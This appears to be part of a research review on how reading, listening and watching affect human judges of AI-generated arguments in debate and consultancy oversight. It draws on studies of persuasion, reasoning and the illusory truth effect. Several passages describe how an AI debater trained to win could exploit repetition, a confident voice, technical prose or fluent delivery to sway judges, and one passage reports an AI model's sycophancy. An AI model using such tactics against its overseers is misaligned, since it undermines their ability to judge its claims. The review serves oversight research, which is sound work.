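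Mifsud (2026), in *A Randomised Educational Study Comparing Reading and Podcast-Based Learning*, kept the content more constant. 106 nursing students in Malta either read material about preventing heart disease or listened to a podcast that NotebookLM had made from it. Mifsud instructed the tool to add no facts and checked the result. On an immediate multiple-choice test, listeners averaged 85.1 out of 100 and readers 81.3. The paper reports a p-value of .081 for this difference, but the spread it reports for the readers' scores implies a p-value nearer .3. The difference is not significant on either figure.

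The trial closest to an overseer's work involved journal clubs, where doctors meet to criticise a research paper. Hanson, Gabor and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Interactive Podcast vs Traditional Reading for Journal Club Preparation*, had 28 trainee doctors prepare once by reading the full paper and once with a NotebookLM podcast and a written briefing. They scored 3.9 out of 5 on a short quiz after reading and 4.2 after using the AI material. They rated their own understanding of the paper's limitations and biases slightly higher after reading (3.4 against 3.1 out of 5). Neither difference was reliable. Limitations and biases matter most to an overseer, but people often misjudge how well they understand something, so these self-ratings are weak evidence.

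The three trials give little sign that AI-generated audio harms immediate recall, but how long the learning lasts is less clear. *Ears for examinations* evaluated revision podcasts for medical students at two centres, without assigning students at random. Students improved straight after using the podcasts, but the gains tended to fade at the centre with the heaviest use. *Verified, not generated* (2026) notes that studies in this area report averages, so they cannot show which students the podcasts help.

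*From Page to Podcast* (Rodrig and Blau, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of the medium from the effect of summarizing. Each of its 120 participants reads or listens to either the full text or an AI-generated summary. The distinction matters for oversight because a summary, whether read or heard, may leave out a qualification that a judge needs.

### From school texts to disputed arguments

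Comprehension tests score answers against the text, so a student who learns what a textbook says about secondary rewards gets the mark without having to judge whether the textbook is right. Someone judging an AI-generated argument does have to decide whether it is right. These experiments therefore measure neither credence nor discrimination, and a medium that improves comprehension could make people more likely to believe both sound and unsound arguments.

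Inferential questions come closest to what a judge does, but they test whether readers can draw a conclusion the writer intended, while a judge has to notice when the writer's own conclusion doesn't follow. Writers of school texts also try to make the connections easy to find. In an AI-generated argument, the remaining errors may be the ones that reviewers tend to miss, as Bowkis and colleagues expect when an AI is trained on human approval. Experiments on reasoning test people's ability to notice errors more directly, because they present tempting wrong answers.

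Still, a gap in comprehension might carry over to verdicts. As a rough illustration, suppose that judges' inferential scores correlate at 0.5 with their accuracy in judging arguments, and that the medium affects verdicts only through comprehension. The gap of 0.36 between readers and listeners would then produce a gap of 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 in accuracy, and the average reader would judge arguments more accurately than about 57% of listeners. The 0.5 correlation is invented, and the true one could be much lower if spotting flaws depends mostly on expertise.

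Many comprehension tests also don't let people see the text while they answer questions, so they partly measure memory, whereas a judge can usually consult the transcript. Delgado and colleagues found an advantage for paper, with an effect size of 0.18 when readers could look back at the text during the test and 0.26 when they couldn't, but this difference could be due to chance. Access to the text might matter more for listeners, since a transcript would let them go back over an argument more easily than speech does.

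Length could matter more for listening than for reading on a screen. An 11-minute podcast contains about 1,650 words at 150 words a minute, so even the AI trials provide little evidence on whether listeners would notice that a claim near the end of a half-hour argument contradicts a definition near the start. A debate might help if an opponent quotes the two passages together, because the listener would not need to remember the first. In consultancy, which has no opponent, the listener would have to notice the contradiction alone.

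## Experiments on reasoning and persuasion in speech, video and text

People who choose the tempting wrong answer in a reasoning experiment make much the same mistake as judges who accept a plausible but flawed argument, although most of the problems are only a sentence or two long. Persuasion experiments use longer messages, but they mostly measure how much people believe a message rather than how well they tell sound arguments from flawed ones.

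### Tempting wrong answers, heard and read

Geipel and Keysar describe five experiments with 1,243 people in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*. Participants solved problems that have an intuitive wrong answer and a correct answer that takes more thought. For example, a runner who passes the person in second place is now in second place, but many people initially think the runner is in the lead.

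In the first experiment, 89 people answered 30 trivia questions, 15 on screen and 15 read aloud. Ten of the questions contained a mistake. One, for example, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (in the Bible, it was Noah). Participants knew that some questions might be faulty and could press a button marked "Wrong". They caught 53% of the faulty questions in writing and 43% in speech. They gave the tempting answer, which is "two" for the Moses question, to 37% of the written ones and 49% of the spoken ones. On the questions without a mistake, the medium made no difference (81% correct in writing and 80% in speech).

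These figures allow a rough estimate of how well participants told sound questions from faulty ones (d′), counting a question as accepted if the participant didn't press "Wrong". In writing, participants accepted 97% of the sound questions and 47% of the faulty ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.96. In speech, they accepted 96% and 57%, for a d′ of about 1.57. The criterion hardly differs (−0.90 in writing and −0.96 in speech), so hearing the questions seems to have made people worse at telling the two kinds apart, and not just more accepting. The estimate depends heavily on the few rejections of sound questions. If people had rejected these equally often in both media, the gap in d′ would be 0.25 instead of 0.38.

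The gap appeared only among people who got the spoken questions first. Those who started with the written questions did about equally well on both. Geipel and Keysar think that reading put this group in an analytic frame of mind, which lasted into the spoken questions. If so, a judge who has to listen to an argument might do better after reading something first, which would be an easy safeguard.

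But practice could produce the same pattern. Suppose writing adds ten points to the detection rate and everyone improves by ten points in the second half of the experiment. People who start with speech would then have a detection rate 20 points higher in writing than in speech, while people who start with writing would have the same rate in both. The medium matters under either explanation, but the practice explanation involves no lasting frame of mind to exploit.

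Geipel and Keysar doubt that the transience of speech explains the gap, because the questions were only one sentence long and listeners did as well as readers on those without errors. The equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a listener can answer an error-free question from its gist but needs the exact words to catch a swapped name.

### Riddles and syllogisms

The second experiment used riddles like the one about the race. Each person either read or heard the riddles, which rules out order effects. Among 353 people at a laboratory in Chicago, readers solved 35% of the riddles and listeners 25%. On two control riddles without a tempting wrong answer, readers scored 88% and listeners 87%. But the controls were very easy (one was about what Rudolph's nose did for Santa's sleigh), so they were unlikely to reveal a general difficulty with listening.

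The third experiment repeated the test in Beijing with 389 Mandarin speakers, and the controls worked less well. As predicted, tempting wrong answers hurt listeners more than readers. Listeners scored 26 points lower on those problems than on the controls, while readers scored 15 points lower. But listeners also did worse overall, and the gap looks too large to come from the tempting problems alone. One control problem asked for the volume of a sandbox, which required listeners to remember its dimensions. Some listeners also missed part of the recording because of connection problems. Excluding participants with missing answers changed the drops only slightly, to 25 points for listeners and 16 for readers, so faulty audio doesn't explain the main result.

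In their fourth experiment, Geipel and Keysar directly tested the effect of transience. A third group read each riddle one phrase at a time, on successive screens, and couldn't go back. Ordinary readers solved 54% of the riddles, phrase-by-phrase readers 47% and listeners 37%. So about 7 points of the 17-point gap between ordinary readers and listeners seem to come from losing sight of the text, and the other 10 from something else about speech.

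Pacing could still be that other factor. People who read one phrase at a time could spend as long as they liked on each phrase, while listeners heard the recording at the speaker's speed. A fairer test would show each phrase for as long as the speaker takes to say it, or let listeners play the recording one phrase at a time.

In the fifth experiment, 149 people judged arguments, as an overseer does. They decided whether each of 12 syllogisms was valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its two premises. Six were valid but had an unbelievable conclusion, and six were invalid but had a believable one. For instance, "roses are living things" is believable but doesn't follow from "all living things need water" and "roses need water." Everyone received the syllogisms one line at a time and couldn't go back.

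Readers judged 60% of the syllogisms correctly and listeners 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Since half of the arguments were valid, readers must have accepted valid arguments 20 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and listeners only 8 points more often. That is a large relative drop in the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but the evidence for it is borderline, with a p-value of .041 on one statistical test and .051 on another. In every syllogism, the logically correct answer conflicted with belief, so we can't tell from this result whether listeners relied more on their beliefs or just reasoned less well.

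### How far the reasoning results carry over

The closest study to a replication is *Lay Rationalism in Speech and Writing* (Rodriguez-Cruz, 2023), a master's thesis that Keysar supervised. Rodriguez-Cruz gave 400 US adults four choices between a sensible option and an appealing one, such as an expensive chocolate shaped like a cockroach and a cheaper one shaped like a heart. If speech encourages intuition, listeners should choose the appealing option more often than readers, but the medium made no detectable difference.

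This is only weak evidence against the original finding, because a preference for heart-shaped chocolate isn't an error. Listeners also spent longer on the questions, which could have cancelled out a tendency to answer by intuition. The written scenarios appeared on slides timed to a calculated reading speed, so readers had no more control over the pace than listeners. The null result is therefore compatible with pacing having caused part of the gap in the earlier experiments. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the five experiments, and one would be worth having before anyone designs an oversight protocol around them.

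If later steps in a long argument repeat a flaw or depend on it, a judge would have more than one chance to notice it. With three independent chances at the detection rates from the trivia experiment, a reader would catch the flaw about 90% of the time and a listener about 81%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a judge who has accepted a false premise once will probably accept it again. The trivia participants also knew that some questions were faulty and what a faulty one looked like, whereas a judge of an AI-generated safety argument doesn't know whether there is an error or what kind to look for.

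### Easy and hard arguments in three media

Chaiken tested persuasion with a longer message in her 1975 thesis, which she and her adviser Alice Eagly published in 1976. It remains a standard reference on the medium of an argument. Her analysis included 252 students who believed they were evaluating a training programme for law students. They first read about a union's demand for compensation after a company stopped paying a Christmas bonus, along with three arguments for the union. Each student then received a law student's 955-word argument for the company as a transcript, an audio recording or a video.

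Each medium had an easy and a hard version with essentially the same content. Sentences averaged about 20 words in the easy version and 30 in the hard one, which also used rarer words, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Students rated their opinion on a 15-point scale. Chaiken measured how far the argument had shifted their opinion by comparing their ratings with those of 47 students who had read only the background. The table gives the average shift towards the company's side, in points.

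| Version | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

Video persuaded most when the argument was easy to understand, and text persuaded most when it was hard, as the reception and yielding model predicts. This reversal was statistically significant overall (p < .001), but most individual comparisons were not. At the strict 1% level that Chaiken used, the hard version persuaded more in text than in audio, but no two media differed reliably for the easy version.

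Readers got seven minutes with the text, about the length of the recordings. At an ordinary reading speed of around 240 words a minute, the text takes four minutes, which left three to reread it. Overseers may not have that extra time. Readers understood the hard version about as well as the easy one, while listeners and viewers understood it less well. A judge who skims a hard transcript once might lose most of the benefit of reading.

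Hard text also persuaded more than easy text, by 1.8 points, though the difference wasn't significant at the 1% level and may be due to chance. If difficulty affected only understanding, it should have lowered belief or left it unchanged. Readers of the hard version also showed a weak tendency to rate the law student as more expert. If this tendency is real, readers took stiff, formal prose as a sign of competence, and an AI system that writes in a technical register could benefit in the same way.

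Chaiken also found that people disliked listening to or watching the hard version. How pleasant students found the experience and how much they remembered predicted their change of opinion about equally well. Among listeners and viewers, the effect of difficulty on opinion disappeared once she allowed for both. So a judge might reject a dense spoken argument partly because it is unpleasant to listen to, whether or not it is right.

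An actor recorded each version twice, once confidently and once hesitantly. Students noticed the difference and thought the confident speaker more expert, but the confident recordings moved their opinions only a little further (3.8 points versus 3.4), and this gap wasn't reliable. This is mildly reassuring about confident synthetic voices, but the comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

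### Longer speeches and other cues

Seven minutes is short for a safety argument, but a 1952 experiment by Haugh, which Chaiken reviews, used 30-minute recordings, about the time it takes to read 5,000 words aloud. Participants either heard a message about a minority group or had 30 minutes to read the transcript. Readers understood more, but listeners changed their opinions more.

This result is the opposite of what we would expect if listeners stopped believing the argument because they lost the thread. However, the difference in opinion was only borderline significant, and everyone read on the first day and listened on the second, so the order may have affected the results. This thin evidence suggests that half an hour of speech can still persuade people who follow it less well than readers do.

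The medium may also change which features of a speaker people respond to. Sparks, Areni and Cox (1998), in *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality*, compared a powerful style of speaking with a powerless one, full of hedges and hesitations, in print, audio and video. They concluded that readers formed opinions by working through the arguments, while listeners and viewers relied more on their impression of the speaker.

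Impressions of a source also influence readers. In a University of Maryland experiment, *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, female students heard or read an advertisement for a mobile phone after learning something good or bad about its source. The source's likability mattered more to listeners, while its expertise mattered more to readers. Moving a judge from audio to text might therefore reduce the influence of likability but increase that of expertise. Mentioning an author's credentials could help a written argument more than a spoken one.

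Pictures seem to draw attention further towards the speaker. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* describes Druckman's analysis of the televised Kennedy-Nixon debate, which found that people who watched relied more on the candidates' personal traits than people who only listened. Animated speakers in an AI debate would give a judge the same kind of irrelevant information.

### Political video against transcripts

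A much larger modern comparison found smaller effects on opinion. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans in two experiments. The first used 48 political advertisements from an archive, on subjects such as healthcare and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about Covid-19, some of them not political. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a transcript with descriptions of the images, or receive nothing.

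The experiments measured belief that an event was real separately from agreement with its message. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, participants first rated whether he had really said this, and then whether they agreed with him. Compared with a transcript, video increased belief that the events were real by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, but increased agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11. The average viewer therefore agreed with the message more strongly than 53% of transcript readers in the first experiment and 54% in the second.

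Agreement is the measure that matters for most AI-generated arguments, because nobody doubts that the AI system produced the words. The larger effect would matter if an AI system supported its case with footage, such as video of an experiment that may never have happened.

Video's advantage over text in changing agreement was small, but not trivial relative to the effect of the messages themselves. Compared with no message, the transcripts moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14, so video roughly doubled the impact of political advertisements. The results varied little across kinds of people or clips. Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overestimated video's advantage, because a literal transcript reads worse than an article.

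Their estimate is hard to reconcile with Chaiken's. Her test statistics imply that opinion scores had a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so easy video was more persuasive than easy text by nearly 0.6 standard deviations, at least five times the modern estimate. But with 42 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0 standard deviations. The larger study is a much better guide to the average effect of a short, easy clip.

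The study by Wittenberg and colleagues is a less certain guide to long technical arguments, because it didn't vary difficulty and many participants must have had settled views on issues such as climate change. An overseer who knows nothing about a technical question has no settled view, much like the students who had just learned of a dispute over a Christmas bonus.

If the modern figure did apply, accuracy would fall only slightly. For example, judges who accept 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones would accept about 83% and 44% if video made every argument seem 0.1 standard deviations more convincing. Their share of correct verdicts would fall from 70% to 69.4%. This result depends on the assumption that video helps sound and unsound arguments equally. Neither this experiment nor the 1975 one tested that assumption, because neither compared sound arguments with unsound ones.

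### AI persuaders with a voice

In studies of AI persuasion, people usually rate their agreement with a claim before and after a conversation with a language model. Most researchers use text, but Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) included a small spoken group in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 argued against each participant's starting view on a claim, for example that social media make people stupid. In the spoken group, 24 people exchanged voice messages with the model over four turns. Each clip lasted at most 30 seconds, and a transcript appeared on the screen.

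The 24 people in the audio group moved further towards the model's side than a control group who had talked about something unrelated (p = .002), and so did 32 people who used text. This shows that a spoken AI system can persuade, but not whether it persuades more than a written one. Groups of 24 and 32 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to detect a difference of about 0.1, like the one between political video and text. The audio group also read a transcript while listening, so they didn't face the memory problems of speech alone.

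In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger spoken experiment in which 616 people talked with a model about the merits of feminism. One version of the model argued for it, one argued against it, and one was instructed not to take sides. This third version also shifted opinions in favour of feminism, so a neutral instruction doesn't guarantee a neutral effect. Every conversation was spoken, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the voice contributed.

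Frantzi and colleagues found that the model's sycophancy, meaning its flattery or accommodation of the person, affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. Theories that treat a speaker's likeability as a cue to believe them would predict an association. But the model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, which left little variation to compare with opinion change, so the researchers could have missed a real effect.

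Some of the best evidence on why AI systems persuade comes from text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters, across 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. They replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. This difference in speed and length gives a reason to think AI systems might be less persuasive in speech.

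In a second experiment, the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had since received coaching, and the model no longer had a lead over them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups of humans and models, this number predicted persuasion very well. The restriction changed length and delay together, so it is unclear from this experiment which mattered more.

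Speech would have a similar but milder restriction. A 294-word message takes about two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, but about a minute and a quarter to read. In a conversation with a time limit, a speaking model would therefore make fewer claims. If the volume of claims drives persuasion, it should persuade less, unless the voice itself adds to its persuasiveness. A debate with a word limit would remove this disadvantage, because speech and text would deliver the same claims.

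Hackenburg and colleagues note that human persuaders could be more effective in audio, on video or in person, where rapport and standing may matter more. They are cautious, citing the small advantage of political video and a study of video conversations in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening did not make them more persuasive.

### Telling lies, fakes and false claims from true ones

Researchers have directly compared how well people tell true from false in different media, using lies and forged recordings. In the 1968 interview study that Chaiken cites, people who watched the interviews were the worst at spotting lies. But *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), a paper on how people perceive deepfakes, describes an experiment in which people judged real and faked political speeches more accurately with sound and pictures than with text alone.

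The two results are compatible if a richer medium helps only when its extra signals carry evidence about the question. A faked speech may contain an odd lip movement or a voice that doesn't quite match the politician's, and a transcript removes both. A liar's face may draw attention while offering little reliable evidence. Even for fakes, the benefit depends on flaws that better software can remove. *Unmasking Illusions* notes that well-synchronised synthetic speech can already be realistic enough to challenge human perception.

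A judge of an AI debate usually knows that both voices are synthetic and wants to know which argument is right. Audio glitches don't help with this unless they occur more often in bad arguments. The judge has to find the evidence in the words, and people can be poor at this even in text. Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the persuaders' claims and found that the share of false ones had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. People had little reason to stop and check anything in these live conversations, so a judge with time and search tools should do better.

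A debater's voice could help a judge if its tone carried information that the words leave out. For example, if the debater spoke hesitantly whenever the underlying model gave a claim a low probability, listeners would have a useful signal that readers lacked. But training the debater to win would favour a confident tone for every claim, and the signal would soon become useless.

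## Experiments on fluency and perceived truth

When an AI debater states the same claim in its opening, rebuttal and closing, the repetition gives the judge no new evidence but makes the claim easier to process. If people treat ease as a sign of truth, repetition alone should make them more confident in the claim. Psychologists have tested this idea since 1977, almost always with single statements that are not part of an argument.

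### The repetition experiment

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Participants first read or hear a list of statements, usually trivia. Some studies also ask them to rate how interesting each statement is. After an unrelated task, such as number puzzles, they rate the truth of a second list of statements, usually in the same session. Half of these are repeated from the first list and half are new. Researchers subtract the average truth rating of the new statements from that of the repeated ones, and call a positive difference the illusory truth effect.

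*That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the original experiment, by Lynn Hasher and colleagues. People rated the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", and rated some of them again two and four weeks later, mixed with new ones. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

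The largest summary of this research, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), combines 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The average effect was 0.57 before correction, but smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as would be expected if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues regressed the effects on the variance of their estimates and used the result to predict the effect in a study with no sampling error. This lowered the average by about a third, to 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). The previous meta-analysis, from 2010, put the effect at 0.39 when researchers compared ratings of repeated statements with earlier ratings of the same statements, and at 0.50 when they compared them with ratings of new statements.

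The existence of the effect is more certain than its size. Henderson and colleagues found that 124 of the 129 studies reporting an overall test (96%) claimed a positive result, an implausibly high rate for studies that were often small. They abandoned a planned meta-analysis because about half the studies reported neither the spread of the ratings nor enough information to calculate it. Ye and colleagues filled such gaps with estimates, and their average effect before correction ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 depending on the values they used.

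An effect of 0.37 standard deviations is also smaller than it sounds. Most of these experiments average each person's ratings over many statements, and these averages vary less from person to person than single ratings do. If the averages had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a six-point scale, an effect of 0.37 would be a shift of about a fifth of a point. We therefore can't conclude that repetition has several times the effect of video, which increased agreement with political messages by about 0.1 standard deviations.

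### What strengthens and weakens the effect

The effect varied a lot between studies. Before correction, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 0.5, nearly as large as their average. If these effects follow a bell curve, repetition would make people believe a statement less in about one in eight experimental set-ups. The table shows Ye and colleagues' corrected averages under different conditions.

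| Condition | Effect (g) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| People judged each statement's truth when they first saw it | 0.10 | 78 |
| People did an unrelated task with the statements | 0.42 | 213 |
| People only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| Written statements | 0.38 | 257 |
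| Spoken statements | 0.30 | 62 |
| Repetition in the same words | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repetition in other words | 0.63 | 16 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
| A sign at first exposure that it was true | 0.70 | 32 |
| A sign at first exposure that it was false | −0.18 | 41 |

The most useful result for oversight is that people showed almost no effect if they had to judge whether each statement was true when they first saw it. The question may have reminded them that some statements were false, or they may have later repeated their first verdict. Warning people at first exposure that some statements were false did not reliably change the effect (0.34 with a warning and 0.44 without). So asking judges to rate each claim as it arrives may work better than telling them to be careful. However, in some experiments this protection was gone when people saw the statements again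 days later.

Repetition had about as strong an effect in speech as in writing, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily, so switching from a transcript to audio probably wouldn't change its influence much. A debater who rephrases a claim may gain as much as one who repeats it word for word, but this is far from settled. The estimate for paraphrase rests on only 16 effect sizes, and the 2010 meta-analysis found a weaker effect for paraphrase than for exact repetition (0.22 against 0.53).

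The smaller effect for headlines may be due to how researchers choose their material. They usually pick trivia that people are unsure about, but they often pick headlines for being real or fake news, which people can often tell apart. Repetition also does not always make extremely implausible statements more believable.

Signs that a statement was false reversed the effect of repetition, so people later rated it as less true than a new statement. The kind of sign seems to matter. In an exploratory breakdown, Ye and colleagues found a strong reversal (−0.90) when researchers told people after the first phase which statements were false. Repetition had no effect (0.01) when statements carried hedges such as "it is unlikely that". Simple "false" labels did not reliably reduce the effect of repetition (0.27), but this estimate rests on only five effect sizes.

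A rebuttal in a debate also tells the judge that a claim is false, but it comes from an opponent with an interest in saying so. Participants had little reason to doubt the researchers' feedback, so a rebuttal would probably do less to cancel the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues note that earlier fears that corrections backfire by repeating the false claim now seem exaggerated. A debater therefore doesn't need to avoid restating a claim when attacking it.

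### Whether knowledge protects people

Repetition may influence judges even when they know the right answer. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements, such as "A sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots," seem truer even to people who showed in a later test that they knew better. The researchers call this knowledge neglect.

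They compared two models of how it might happen. Let k be the chance that a person knows whether a statement is true, f the chance that they go by its familiarity and answer "true", and b the chance that they answer "true" when they guess.

In the first model, people use their knowledge if they have any, and familiarity affects only the remaining answers:

P("true" for a true statement) = k + (1 − k)[f + (1 − f)b]

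P("true" for a false statement) = (1 − k)[f + (1 − f)b]

In the second model, familiarity comes first, and people consult their knowledge only when they don't go by familiarity:

P("true" for a true statement) = f + (1 − f)[k + (1 − k)b]

P("true" for a false statement) = f + (1 − f)(1 − k)b

In each model, subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap between acceptance of true and false statements. In the first model the gap is k, no matter how often people hear the statements. In the second it is (1 − f)k, so it shrinks as the influence of familiarity grows.

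Suppose a judge knows the answer for 60% of claims and guesses "true" half the time on the rest, and that f is zero for new claims and 0.2 for repeated ones. The judge accepts 80% of new true claims and 20% of new false ones. For repeated claims, both models predict 84% acceptance of true ones, but the first predicts 24% acceptance of false ones and the second predicts 36%. If half the claims are true, repetition leaves the share of correct verdicts at 80% in the first model and lowers it to 74% in the second.

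In signal detection terms, the first model describes a lower threshold for accepting claims, and the second also describes worse discrimination between true and false claims. Heck and Schmidt (2024), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, designed three online experiments to tell the two models apart. They varied what participants knew and told them what share of the statements was true.

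Fazio and colleagues favoured the model in which familiarity comes first, but psychologists still dispute how knowledge and familiarity interact. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) revisits their evidence and the claim that fluency dominates knowledge.

Most of the wider literature can't settle the dispute, because only 8% of the studies that Henderson and colleagues catalogued tested whether participants already knew the answers. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect for true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). But both models predict this result when hardly anyone knows the answers, since the models become identical when k is zero. TED, a database of truth-effect experiments with 778,741 individual trials, could support a finer analysis.

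*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyzes response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two answers. When the analysis covered only the time people took to answer after reading a statement, repetition made them lean towards "true" from the start but did not speed up the build-up of evidence. When the analysis also included reading time, repetition did both. This suggests that a lower threshold for answering "true" is part of the explanation but perhaps not all of it.

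The dispute matters most for judges who could check some of an argument's steps. If people rely on familiarity before their knowledge, repetition could lead these judges to accept a false step that they knew enough to reject. Judges who can't check any steps already have little ability to tell true claims from false ones, and would accept more repeated claims under either model.

### When repetition is evidence

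*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that believing repeated claims more improves accuracy when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. For example, suppose a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and the source's errors on different occasions are independent. After hearing one answer, a listener should be 80% confident in it. If the source later gives the same answer again, that confidence should rise to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

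A repeated answer adds no evidence if the source is only copying its first answer. An AI debater that restates its claim in round three is usually doing this, because it can see its earlier turns and is trying to win. Even separate runs of one model may share the same mistake. So the habit of trusting repeated claims, which works well with honest people who are occasionally careless, could mislead someone judging AI debates.

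Repetition may also benefit the speaker. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) concludes from four preregistered experiments that a source gains credibility when people hear its statements again. If this applies to debates, a debater could gain credibility for a doubtful claim by repeating a few harmless ones. Judges may not correct for the effect, since people tend to underestimate how much repetition influences them (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025).

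### Colour contrast and its reversal

Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but people may also remember having seen the statement and take that as evidence. Researchers have therefore also varied how easy a statement is to read. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance.

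People can learn to treat ease of processing as a sign that a statement is false. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Christian Unkelbach in which high-contrast statements were false and low-contrast ones were true during a training phase. Participants then rated repeated statements as less likely to be true than new ones, apparently because they had learned to associate ease in general with falsehood.

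Rita Silva and colleagues later found a limit to this result. They gave participants similar training, then varied contrast and repetition at the same time. Participants distrusted high-contrast statements but still believed repeated statements more than new ones. Training judges to distrust attractive formatting might therefore leave the effect of repetition unchanged, especially in a transcript that contains both.

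Vogel and colleagues tested whether different kinds of fluency influence different judgments. In their first experiment, 264 people saw trivia statements in high or low contrast. Some of the statements paraphrased ones they had seen earlier. Some participants rated how true the statements were, and others rated how attractive they looked. Across two experiments, repetition had more influence on truth ratings, and contrast had more influence on attractiveness ratings.

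The difference in contrast affected ratings of appearance more than repetition did, which makes it less likely that the difference was too weak to affect truth ratings much. For a judge reading on an ordinary, legible screen, a slightly crisper typeface probably matters less than seeing a claim several times.

### Clear recordings and polished lectures

Some experiments have tested the effect of fluency using connected speech, which is closer to an AI-generated argument than isolated statements are. Newman and Schwarz (2018) played people the same scientific conference talks with good or poor sound, then repeated the experiment with radio interviews of scientists. People thought less of both the research and the researcher when the sound was poor.

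These listeners were evaluating a whole talk, so fluency affects more than judgments of trivia. But they rated qualities such as the merit of the research, and didn't have to find a flaw or choose between opposing conclusions. Poor sound can also make listeners miss parts of a talk, which is a legitimate reason to be less impressed by it. In an audio debate, the simplest precaution is to give both debaters the same sound quality. Consultancy has no second speaker for comparison, so clear sound could make a consultant more believable whether it is right or wrong.

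Polished delivery can also make people overestimate what they have learned. Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) showed students one of two short videos that used the same script to explain why calico cats are nearly always female. In one, the instructor stood upright, spoke fluently and looked at the camera. In the other, she hunched over her notes and read from them haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but they did not remember reliably more when tested.

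The students' overconfidence resembles that of people who read on screen under time pressure. But the students predicted how much they would remember of a one-minute explanation. They didn't say how likely it was to be true, so we can't tell from this experiment whether fluent delivery also makes people overconfident in their verdicts on a long argument.

### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease makes people less critical, making an argument harder to read might make them think more carefully. Adam Alter and colleagues (2007) gave 40 students three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. With an easy font, 90% of the students got at least one problem wrong, compared with 35% with a small, grey, hard-to-read font.

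Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment on hard-to-read fonts with 16 attempts to replicate it. They found that the fonts made people slightly slower but did not increase the number of correct answers. They also found no benefit when they looked separately at people of higher and lower ability and at different settings.

Making a text harder to read doesn't seem to help people learn from it either. A 2018 meta-analysis by Heping Xie and colleagues found that hard-to-read text increased study time but didn't improve people's recall or their ability to apply what they had learned.

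There is little reason to print AI arguments in an awkward font or otherwise make them unpleasant to read, because the extra effort goes into recognising the words and leaves a judge less time for the argument. A task that directs effort at the reasoning, such as rating each premise, looks more promising, though the evidence for that comes from experiments on single statements.

### Repetition over several rounds

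Research on repetition is extensive, but most of it applies only loosely to a debate with several rounds. In Henderson and colleagues' map of 181 studies, 75% used trivia, 82% repeated statements word for word, and only 4% repeated the gist in different words. In 85% of studies, people saw each statement once before the test, and 92% held a single test session. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed a statement more than once before people judged it, so their average of 0.37 is for a single repetition.

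The few studies with more repetitions suggest that belief keeps rising, but more slowly. In Hasher's experiment, ratings of the repeated statements rose with each of the three sessions. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure added the most and later ones added less and less. The pattern was roughly logarithmic, so going from one exposure to two adds as much as going from two to four. On such a curve, a claim a debater states in all three rounds would gain about 1.6 times as much as a claim stated in two.

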